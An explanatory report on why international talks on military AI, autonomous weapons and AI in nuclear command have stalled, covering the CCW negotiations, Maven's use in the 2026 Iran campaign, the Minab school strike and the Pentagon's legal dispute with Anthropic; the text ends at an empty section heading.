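# Why progress on governing military AI has stalled, especially for AI in nuclear weapons

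## What is military AI, and what would it mean to govern it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets and firing weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, also includes surveillance and cyber operations in its *Frequently asked questions*. Governing military AI means setting rules for how states may build and use these systems, and giving states some reason to follow the rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, one part of the subject, at the United Nations since 2014. As of early December 2026, they have not agreed on a treaty that limits any part of military AI.

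The gap matters most for nuclear weapons, which nine states have: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Several of these governments say humans will stay in control of their nuclear weapons, but they have not supported UN texts that would commit them to this.

### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is an armed drone that carries a stored profile of a tank, flies over an area, and strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile. The operator chooses the profile and the area but, as the ICRC (2026) stresses, cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit. Autonomous weapons need not contain AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military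 Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons. But governments worry mainly about machine learning, which could let weapons work in open, changing surroundings and pick out individual people.

States have not agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons, and small changes in wording affect which weapons are covered. The main talks are held in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the research arm of the US Congress, the group provisionally accepted a description of systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention. By December 2025 the group's running draft, the *Rolling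 text* (2025), used "identify, select, and engage" instead. A weapon that only selects among targets a person has already identified would fit the earlier wording but might not fit the later one.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US Department of Defense classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, as some guided missiles do. A human "on the loop" monitors the weapon and can halt an attack. With a human "out of the loop", a person activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

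A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to act. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or propose a response. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons by their role in the targeting cycle, in which a military sets its goals, develops lists of targets, carries out the attack and assesses the result. Autonomous weapons act only during the attack, whereas decision-support systems can shape every stage. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill them directly, but a decision-support system's error kills only if a person acts on it. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers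 call automation bias. An officer who approves every recommendation may therefore contribute very little to decisions that are formally under human control.

The third kind is AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state manages its nuclear weapons and orders their use. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American system, which has more than 250 components. Satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of launch, and ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it. Command posts, including a centre in the Pentagon and several aircraft, keep the president in touch with advisers and commanders. Phone lines, undersea cables, radios and satellites carry orders to missile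 silos, submarines and bombers. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and maintained. The whole system has to meet an "always/never" requirement, which means that the president's order must always get through and that no weapon may ever be launched or go off by accident or without that order. Successive governments built the system piece by piece over decades, and the United States is now replacing much of it.

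An example of AI in NC3 would be software that screens satellite data for signs of a missile launch and gives officers an assessment. This is a decision-support system, but its use in NC3 sets it apart from others because an intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes and a wrong assessment could contribute to a nuclear war. A rule against machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves would not cover this software. Even that narrower rule does not exist in law. Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

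These differences determine which talks can cover which systems. The Geneva group works on autonomous weapons, so decision-support systems have no negotiation of their own. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states could add them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special rules for them. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will.

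### The law that already applies

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already governs AI weapons without a new treaty. The Geneva group, known as the GGE on LAWS, wrote in its draft that this law covers all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future".

In outline, the law has four requirements that bear on AI:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
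- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to check what they are attacking and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
- Weapons reviews: before it adopts a new weapon, a state must examine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts this duty on the protocol's parties.

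These duties fall on people and states. The ICRC told the UN that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, since the system cannot. Commanders can still use decision-support software, which the ICRC accepts may help them avoid civilian harm if it is designed and used properly.

Governments disagree about whether this is enough. The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons, and in a 2018 white paper it argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The case for new rules rests on the delay between a person's decision and the machine's strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. An opponent may lawfully attack the bus while it carries soldiers, but if the army returns it before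 the weapon finds it, the weapon destroys a civilian bus. Better accuracy would not prevent this, because the weapon hits exactly what its user told it to look for. A tank or a warship does not change status in this way, so the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts that they could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers.

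### Kinds of rule, from strongest to weakest

A treaty is the strongest instrument because it is binding under international law, but it binds only the states that join it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons outright, yet it places no duty on any nuclear-armed state because none has joined. A treaty's effect also depends on whether its wording requires something or only recommends it. The Geneva group's December 2025 draft, which is not a treaty, uses "it is prohibited" for autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law. It uses only "should" for the practical means of human control, such as limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A treaty with this wording would mostly prohibit what is already illegal, and its measures for human control would only be recommendations.

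Resolutions of the UN General Assembly come next. They carry the weight of a public vote by the world's governments but do not legally bind states, because the UN Charter only lets the Assembly make recommendations on such matters. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems and "urges" nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Despite the strong language, neither paragraph is legally binding. The only paragraph that opens with "decides" puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which the Assembly does have the power to do.

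A political declaration is a statement of intent that governments choose to endorse. A government that breaks its word damages only its reputation, and only if others find out. In November 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. Two leaders can also make a declaration jointly, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they affirmed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

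A unilateral policy binds a government's own forces but creates no obligations to other states. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has said that "appropriate" is a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the setting. "Judgment" does not mean manual control of the weapon. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous systems before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The department can change the directive at any time but must notify Congress within 30 days. Still, American officers must follow the directive but not a General Assembly resolution,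 so a rule's legal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect.

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce mistrust between states, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of a military exercise. They don't limit any weapons, and a state can stop taking part without breaking a rule. For AI, they could include telling other governments how a state reviews its weapons. The Geneva group's draft encourages this exchange, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.

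### Consensus, majority and the choice of forum

The CCW works by consensus, so any participating state can block an agreement by objecting, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. Whatever does pass is likely to be limited to what the most reluctant states will accept. Consensus also affects the work well before a final vote. The group's mandate, which the CCW (2025) repeats in its official record, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so a state that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding that there would be one. The group also agreed that nothing was settled until everything was, so states could still object late in the talks to paragraphs they had already accepted.

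The General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, decide by majority vote, so no state has a veto. Large majorities are common. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states supported the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, up from 156 the year before, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But the 2025 resolution, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) describes it, called on the CCW's member states to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". This sent the matter back to the CCW, where any one opposing state could block it.

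Consensus and voting both have a reasonable defence. Consensus keeps the leading military powers in the negotiations, and a rule on autonomous weapons that they reject will not restrain the armies most likely to use those weapons. But it also gives every state a veto, so a state that gains from delay can impose it on everyone. States that want strong text therefore prefer to vote, while states that want few limits on what they can do prefer consensus.

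| Forum | What it covers | How it decides | Nuclear weapons in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group and conferences (Geneva) | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | No, conventional weapons only |
| UN General Assembly and First Committee (New York) | All disarmament and security matters | Majority vote; resolutions do not bind | Yes |
| REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain, since 2023) | Military AI in general | Each state chooses whether to endorse the outcome | Yes, in voluntary terms |
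| US Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI in general | Each state chooses whether to endorse it | No specific commitment |
| Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), about every five years | Nuclear weapons | Consensus | Yes |
| Talks between two governments, such as the United States and China | Whatever the two choose | Both must agree | Yes, if both wish |

Of the UN forums in the table, the CCW is the only one where states have tried to prepare a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and it does not cover nuclear weapons. The General Assembly can take up AI in NC3 and pass a text over the objections of nuclear-armed states, but the text would not bind them. In any forum, a binding limit on AI in nuclear systems would need the consent of the states that own those systems.

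### What counts as stalled

Diplomacy is slow, and a lack of results does not prove that talks have failed. Three signs can be checked against the record.

One sign of a stall is the absence of a binding limit. This is weak evidence on its own, since every young negotiation lacks one, but it counts for more as the years pass and armies field the systems in question. It is stronger evidence when participants repeatedly reach a date they set for a decision and then set another. The CCW's states did this in November 2026, when they gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord. Activity between these dates does not rule out a stall. The expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and its chair could fairly present that as an achievement, but a report on the elements of an instrument does not limit any state's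 weapons.

The clearest sign of stalled progress is the loss of text that states had already accepted, because it means the talks have moved backwards. Losing wording that one delegation or a chair had only proposed does not count. The limit on targets is harder to classify. Under the December 2025 draft, which the Geneva group described as provisionally agreed, states were to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". By August 2026 the ICRC was asking states to restore a restriction to targets that are military by nature, and cited the December clause as an earlier version of it. Because the agreement was provisional, this is a smaller loss than the deletion of a formally adopted commitment, but it still counts.

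## How far has military use of AI run ahead of the rules?

By 2026 armed forces had fielded many of the systems that a binding limit would cover. The best-documented case is the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of a program called Maven Smart System. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

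### What the software did in Iran

Maven is a decision-support system built for the Pentagon by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user picks a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

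Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the jobs people still do in the targeting process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff compile thousands of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, but Maven lets far fewer people do the work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the best targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000.

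There is good evidence that Maven speeds up targeting, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate. The strike totals don't show how many targets Maven proposed, or how long an officer spent on each. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it bases this partly on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites less favourable Pentagon data from 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has improved since, so these figures may understate its accuracy in 2026.

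It is also unclear how much Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One disputes this description of the system. The parts of Maven that merge data and assess damage are older than any language model, and it says Claude helps users work with the other modules but does not itself recommend targets. Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance. These accounts would be consistent if Claude mostly sorts what other models have found, but the public evidence does not show whether that is the case.

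### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts run as high as 175. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but American records still listed it as a military site.

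In March, US officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's sources also blamed people, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software, in an investigation summarised by EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

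The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The mistake began with an old record that people had failed to correct. Maven then carried it into a list of proposed strikes. Work on such lists took hours in earlier wars but now took minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. If so, a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the school. A useful rule would also have to cover how fresh the data must be, who checks it, and how much time they get.

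### Ukraine, Russia, Israel and China

In Ukraine, AI is used mostly on board drones. An operator picks a target on a video feed, and software then keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Some software also looks for targets by itself, but Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian companies that Livingstone interviewed leave the final decision to strike to a person. Manufacturers have reason to sound careful but little reason to play down their own product, so Matviyuk's estimate is fairly credible. It is harder to know what individual units do at the front.

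Much of the public evidence about Russia's military use of AI comes from its enemy, Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself using an American-made Nvidia computer module. If that is right, the V2U fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian investigators can examine the wreckage, so their account of the hardware is fairly strong, but wreckage is weaker evidence of how often Russian crews let the software choose targets.

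The best-known evidence on Israel concerns a system called Lavender. In an April 2024 report by the magazine +972, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. No outsider has been able to audit either account. According to Defense One, Israel's forces are even more prone than America's to producing targets faster than people can verify them.

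China is the hardest to judge because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Its military writers have long described a shift to "intelligentised" warfare. In October 2025 Reuters reported on Chinese patents, research papers and procurement records for AI-guided drone swarms, robot dogs and planning software. One product, from the state arms maker Norinco, was a vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could drive itself on combat-support missions. These documents are good evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but they give little indication of what its units can use today or what its officers would have to approve.

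### The Pentagon's programme and its budget

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

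Hegseth then reorganised the department around autonomous systems. By early July an order provided for a new manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the top (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), equal in rank to the commands that run American operations in entire regions of the world. The command is still a proposal, but the officials in charge have set deadlines for the next steps, Vincent reported on 2 December (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

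For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which it listed separately in its budget for the first time. For 2027 it requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system that helps commanders manage strikes. By then Palantir's Maven contract had passed a ceiling of $1 billion. These sums cover different years and partly overlap, so they can't be added together. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme that has its own place in the budget and is much harder to cancel than an experiment.

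### What national rules require

The main American rule is still Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, before both the war and the "AI-first" strategy. It requires human judgment, senior review, realistic testing and trained operators. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including human-supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden mass attacks.

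The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Maven, the software that helped plan thousands of strikes on Iran, is neither because it only advises people, so the directive's reviews and tests do not apply to it. Even for weapons, the directive's scope is open to argument. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over rewriting them completely.

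Pressure for speed also affects the approvals around the directive. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the Pentagon's slow process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). There is good reason to move faster, since cheap drones now threaten American bases. But many counter-drone weapons have to react faster than a person can, and careful testing matters most for weapons of that kind.

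Other national rules are similarly flexible. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this leaves the armed forces to decide how much involvement is enough.

### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

With no law to stop particular uses, Anthropic tried to limit them through its terms of service. The terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits, and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

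In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, as though it were essential to national security.

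Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and signed it on 3 March. Claude remained part of Maven during the attack on Iran.

The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to the usage limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond those limits. But the worry about dependence does not rest only on Michael's disputed account of the talks. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues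 that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused a procurement law aimed at saboteurs. The court noted that the government no longer pressed its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into deployed models, and that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close".

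On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the majority had pointed to the unpredictability of AI models at the hearing in May. They suggested that this could justify removing Claude altogether. Anthropic had set its limit on autonomous warfare for a similar reason, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for some uses.

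On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. No decision had been reported by early December.

Even if Anthropic won its case completely, its limits would not return. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A limit in a contract lasts only while the customer needs that supplier. It also gives other governments no assurance, because they are not party to the contract and cannot check it.

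### Does use in war harden positions?

A state loses little by agreeing to ban a weapon it has never used. Once its forces rely on the weapon, it knows much better what it would give up by accepting a limit. American planners can cite a targeting cell that needs 20 people instead of 2,000, and a first day in Iran with ten times the usual number of strikes. They would also have to assume that an enemy might ignore the limit. That risk is immediate for Ukraine, which is fighting a larger army that uses similar drones.

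Habits and contracts also make military AI harder to give up. In a March story carried by The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon might find Claude difficult to give up even after it broke with Anthropic. Michael admitted that the department had relied on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch on another in its classified systems. If replacing one model is this hard, officials will probably resist a treaty that restricts the whole category. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that such tools become normal as they spread, and that speed may then crowd out human consideration.

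Still, this is an inference from incentives, and the timing only partly supports it. The United States argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, long before the war with Iran, so combat use did not create its opposition. When the November 2026 talks in Geneva ended with a weak outcome, activists criticised the military powers, especially Russia and the United States, according to an Associated Press story that Arab News carried. Both countries had used AI in war by then, but they had also resisted binding rules for years. Using AI in war more plausibly makes an existing position harder to change.

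Some limits would also take away less of AI's advantage than the headline numbers might lead readers to expect. If a rule required one officer to spend ten minutes checking each target, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. That would roughly double the size of the 20-person cell but leave it far smaller than the one in Iraq. Proper checks might take much longer, but even an hour per target would need only 125 officers. Militaries would lose nearly all of the advantage under an outright ban on AI targeting, but only a small part of it under a minimum standard for review. Ukrainian companies that already leave the final decision to a person would lose little from a rule that required it.

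Opponents of early rules reply that AI can make strikes more accurate, so limiting it could lead to more civilian deaths. They can fairly point to Minab. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share data. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software that compared old and new images and searched analysts' notes might have caught the mistake. An overly broad rule could forbid such software, or a weapon that defends a base against a swarm of drones.

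This is a strong argument against broad bans but a weaker one against narrower rules. The ICRC's proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and would not restrict software that checks for schools. The benefits American officials cite for Maven are also mostly speed and volume. Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The same software could give officers more time to check each target, but only if commanders don't use all the time saved to strike more targets.

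## Why have thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

The CCW can adopt a treaty only if no member objects, and the United States and Russia object. Other governments resisted binding rules more quietly, and some that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours of the November 2026 conference because they feared getting nothing. The consensus rule explains why there is no treaty, but it explains less well why the armies that use these weapons face no new limits, since a treaty their governments refused to join would not have bound them.

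### From questions to a draft

The CCW exists to produce treaties of this kind. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework to which they add protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the members that separately consent to it. The latest of the five protocols, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

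In November 2013 the CCW's members asked for an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raised. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Members take their larger decisions at review conferences, held about every five years, and the Fifth Review Conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

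The group's first substantive result came in 2019, when it agreed on eleven guiding principles. The principles state that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people stay responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that new policies should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology. They did not require any state to give up a weapon, and they leave open how much control a person must have over these weapons, which has been the main dispute ever since.

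The next review conference, in December 2021, was an obvious chance to go further, but the group could not agree on a report for it. The group's chair issued a summary instead, which Digital Watch describes in *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The conference told the group to continue and to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that the GGE on LAWS (2022) repeats in its report.

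In November 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task: to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the main parts of a possible agreement, by the end of 2026. A Dutch diplomat read out the full mandate in a briefing, Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and called it "a carefully crafted formula". The mandate also covers "other possible measures" and "other options", so a state that wanted only voluntary guidelines could argue for them under it.

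In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law, and regulate all others. The president of the ICRC joined his appeal that October. The CCW also had a 2026 deadline, but only for a list of elements. It met that deadline without producing the treaty Guterres had called for.

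### More support for a weaker text

The Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024 and wrote successive versions of the elements, known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later 76 states had taken this view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks and favours a treaty. Seventy of the 76 were among the CCW's 128 members, so for the first time a majority of members was ready to negotiate from a particular draft.

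Opinion was more evenly divided among the states that spoke most. At the March 2026 session, 26 countries made five or more statements. By Automated Decision Research's count, 13 of them supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often. At the final session, which began on 31 August, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had made ten or more statements by the last morning. How often a state speaks matters when a group drafts by consensus, because any state that dislikes a paragraph can reopen it until the session ends, and its supporters cannot lock it in.

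In September 2025 delegations disagreed over whether the text should cover only "lethal" systems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a campaign group that follows disarmament talks, warned that this would leave other autonomous weapons completely unregulated. The United States told the same session that states needed both quality and consensus, and that it was confident they could achieve both. Belgium was less confident, and before the last session it warned of a "consensus spree", which WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, took to mean deleting paragraphs until nobody objected.

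According to a United Nations transcript, the chair opened the last session by describing the group's task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" than its mandate. The group adopted its report on 4 September. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down and blames both countries. Løvold supports a treaty, but the timing supports part of this complaint. The 76 states had backed versions that were under discussion between May 2025 and the first day of the final session. The group sent the review conference the version that remained after five more days of objections.

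### Who wants what

Seven countries did the most to promote a binding protocol: Mexico, Brazil, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. Halfway through the review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a looser test. Automated Decision Research counts 130 because it includes every state that has expressed general support since its monitoring began.

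The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters story in The Moscow Times. The United States has favoured voluntary norms, but Russia has been reluctant to agree to any negotiation, even one that might end in a voluntary text.

Several American allies were closer to the US position than the campaign's totals might suggest. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. These are second-hand accounts of closed talks, but they are consistent with the compromise wording that appeared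 on the last night.

China has supported a ban in principle, though a very narrow one. Its 2018 paper for the expert group listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they could expand their own abilities by learning. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so such a ban would restrict armies little. India has argued that a treaty would be premature and that the subject belongs in the CCW. China abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and India voted against it. Neither was among the five countries that opposed the 2026 resolution.

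### Does existing law already do the job?

Opponents of a new treaty argue that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, which nobody disputes. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, for example, is already illegal. They say a new treaty would therefore either add nothing to existing law or go beyond it and possibly forbid weapons that a careful commander could use lawfully. The technology also changes fast, and a rule written for today's drones could block safer ones later. Russia adds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, a position that Jurist traces to a Russian working paper from 2024.

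Most governments at the conference replied that states had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search for a target, or over how wide an area, before the commander's judgement is out of date. One army might allow thirty minutes and another three days, and both could call their practice lawful. National weapons reviews cannot settle this, because each state conducts its own and usually keeps the results secret. The United States, Israel and India are not even parties to the protocol that requires these reviews.

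The claim that existing law suffices is therefore a strong objection to a treaty that merely restates the law, but a much weaker one to limits on time, area and types of target, which no specific rule covers. The claim is also hard to reconcile with what Russia rejected in November. If the law already prohibits everything that ought to be illegal, a text containing "prohibitions and restrictions" should place few new limits on a law-abiding state. A government might still fear that agreed wording would narrow its own reading of the law while an enemy ignored the treaty. That worry is serious, but it concerns enforcement and military advantage and has little to do with gaps in the law.

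### Why did 163 votes not move the CCW?

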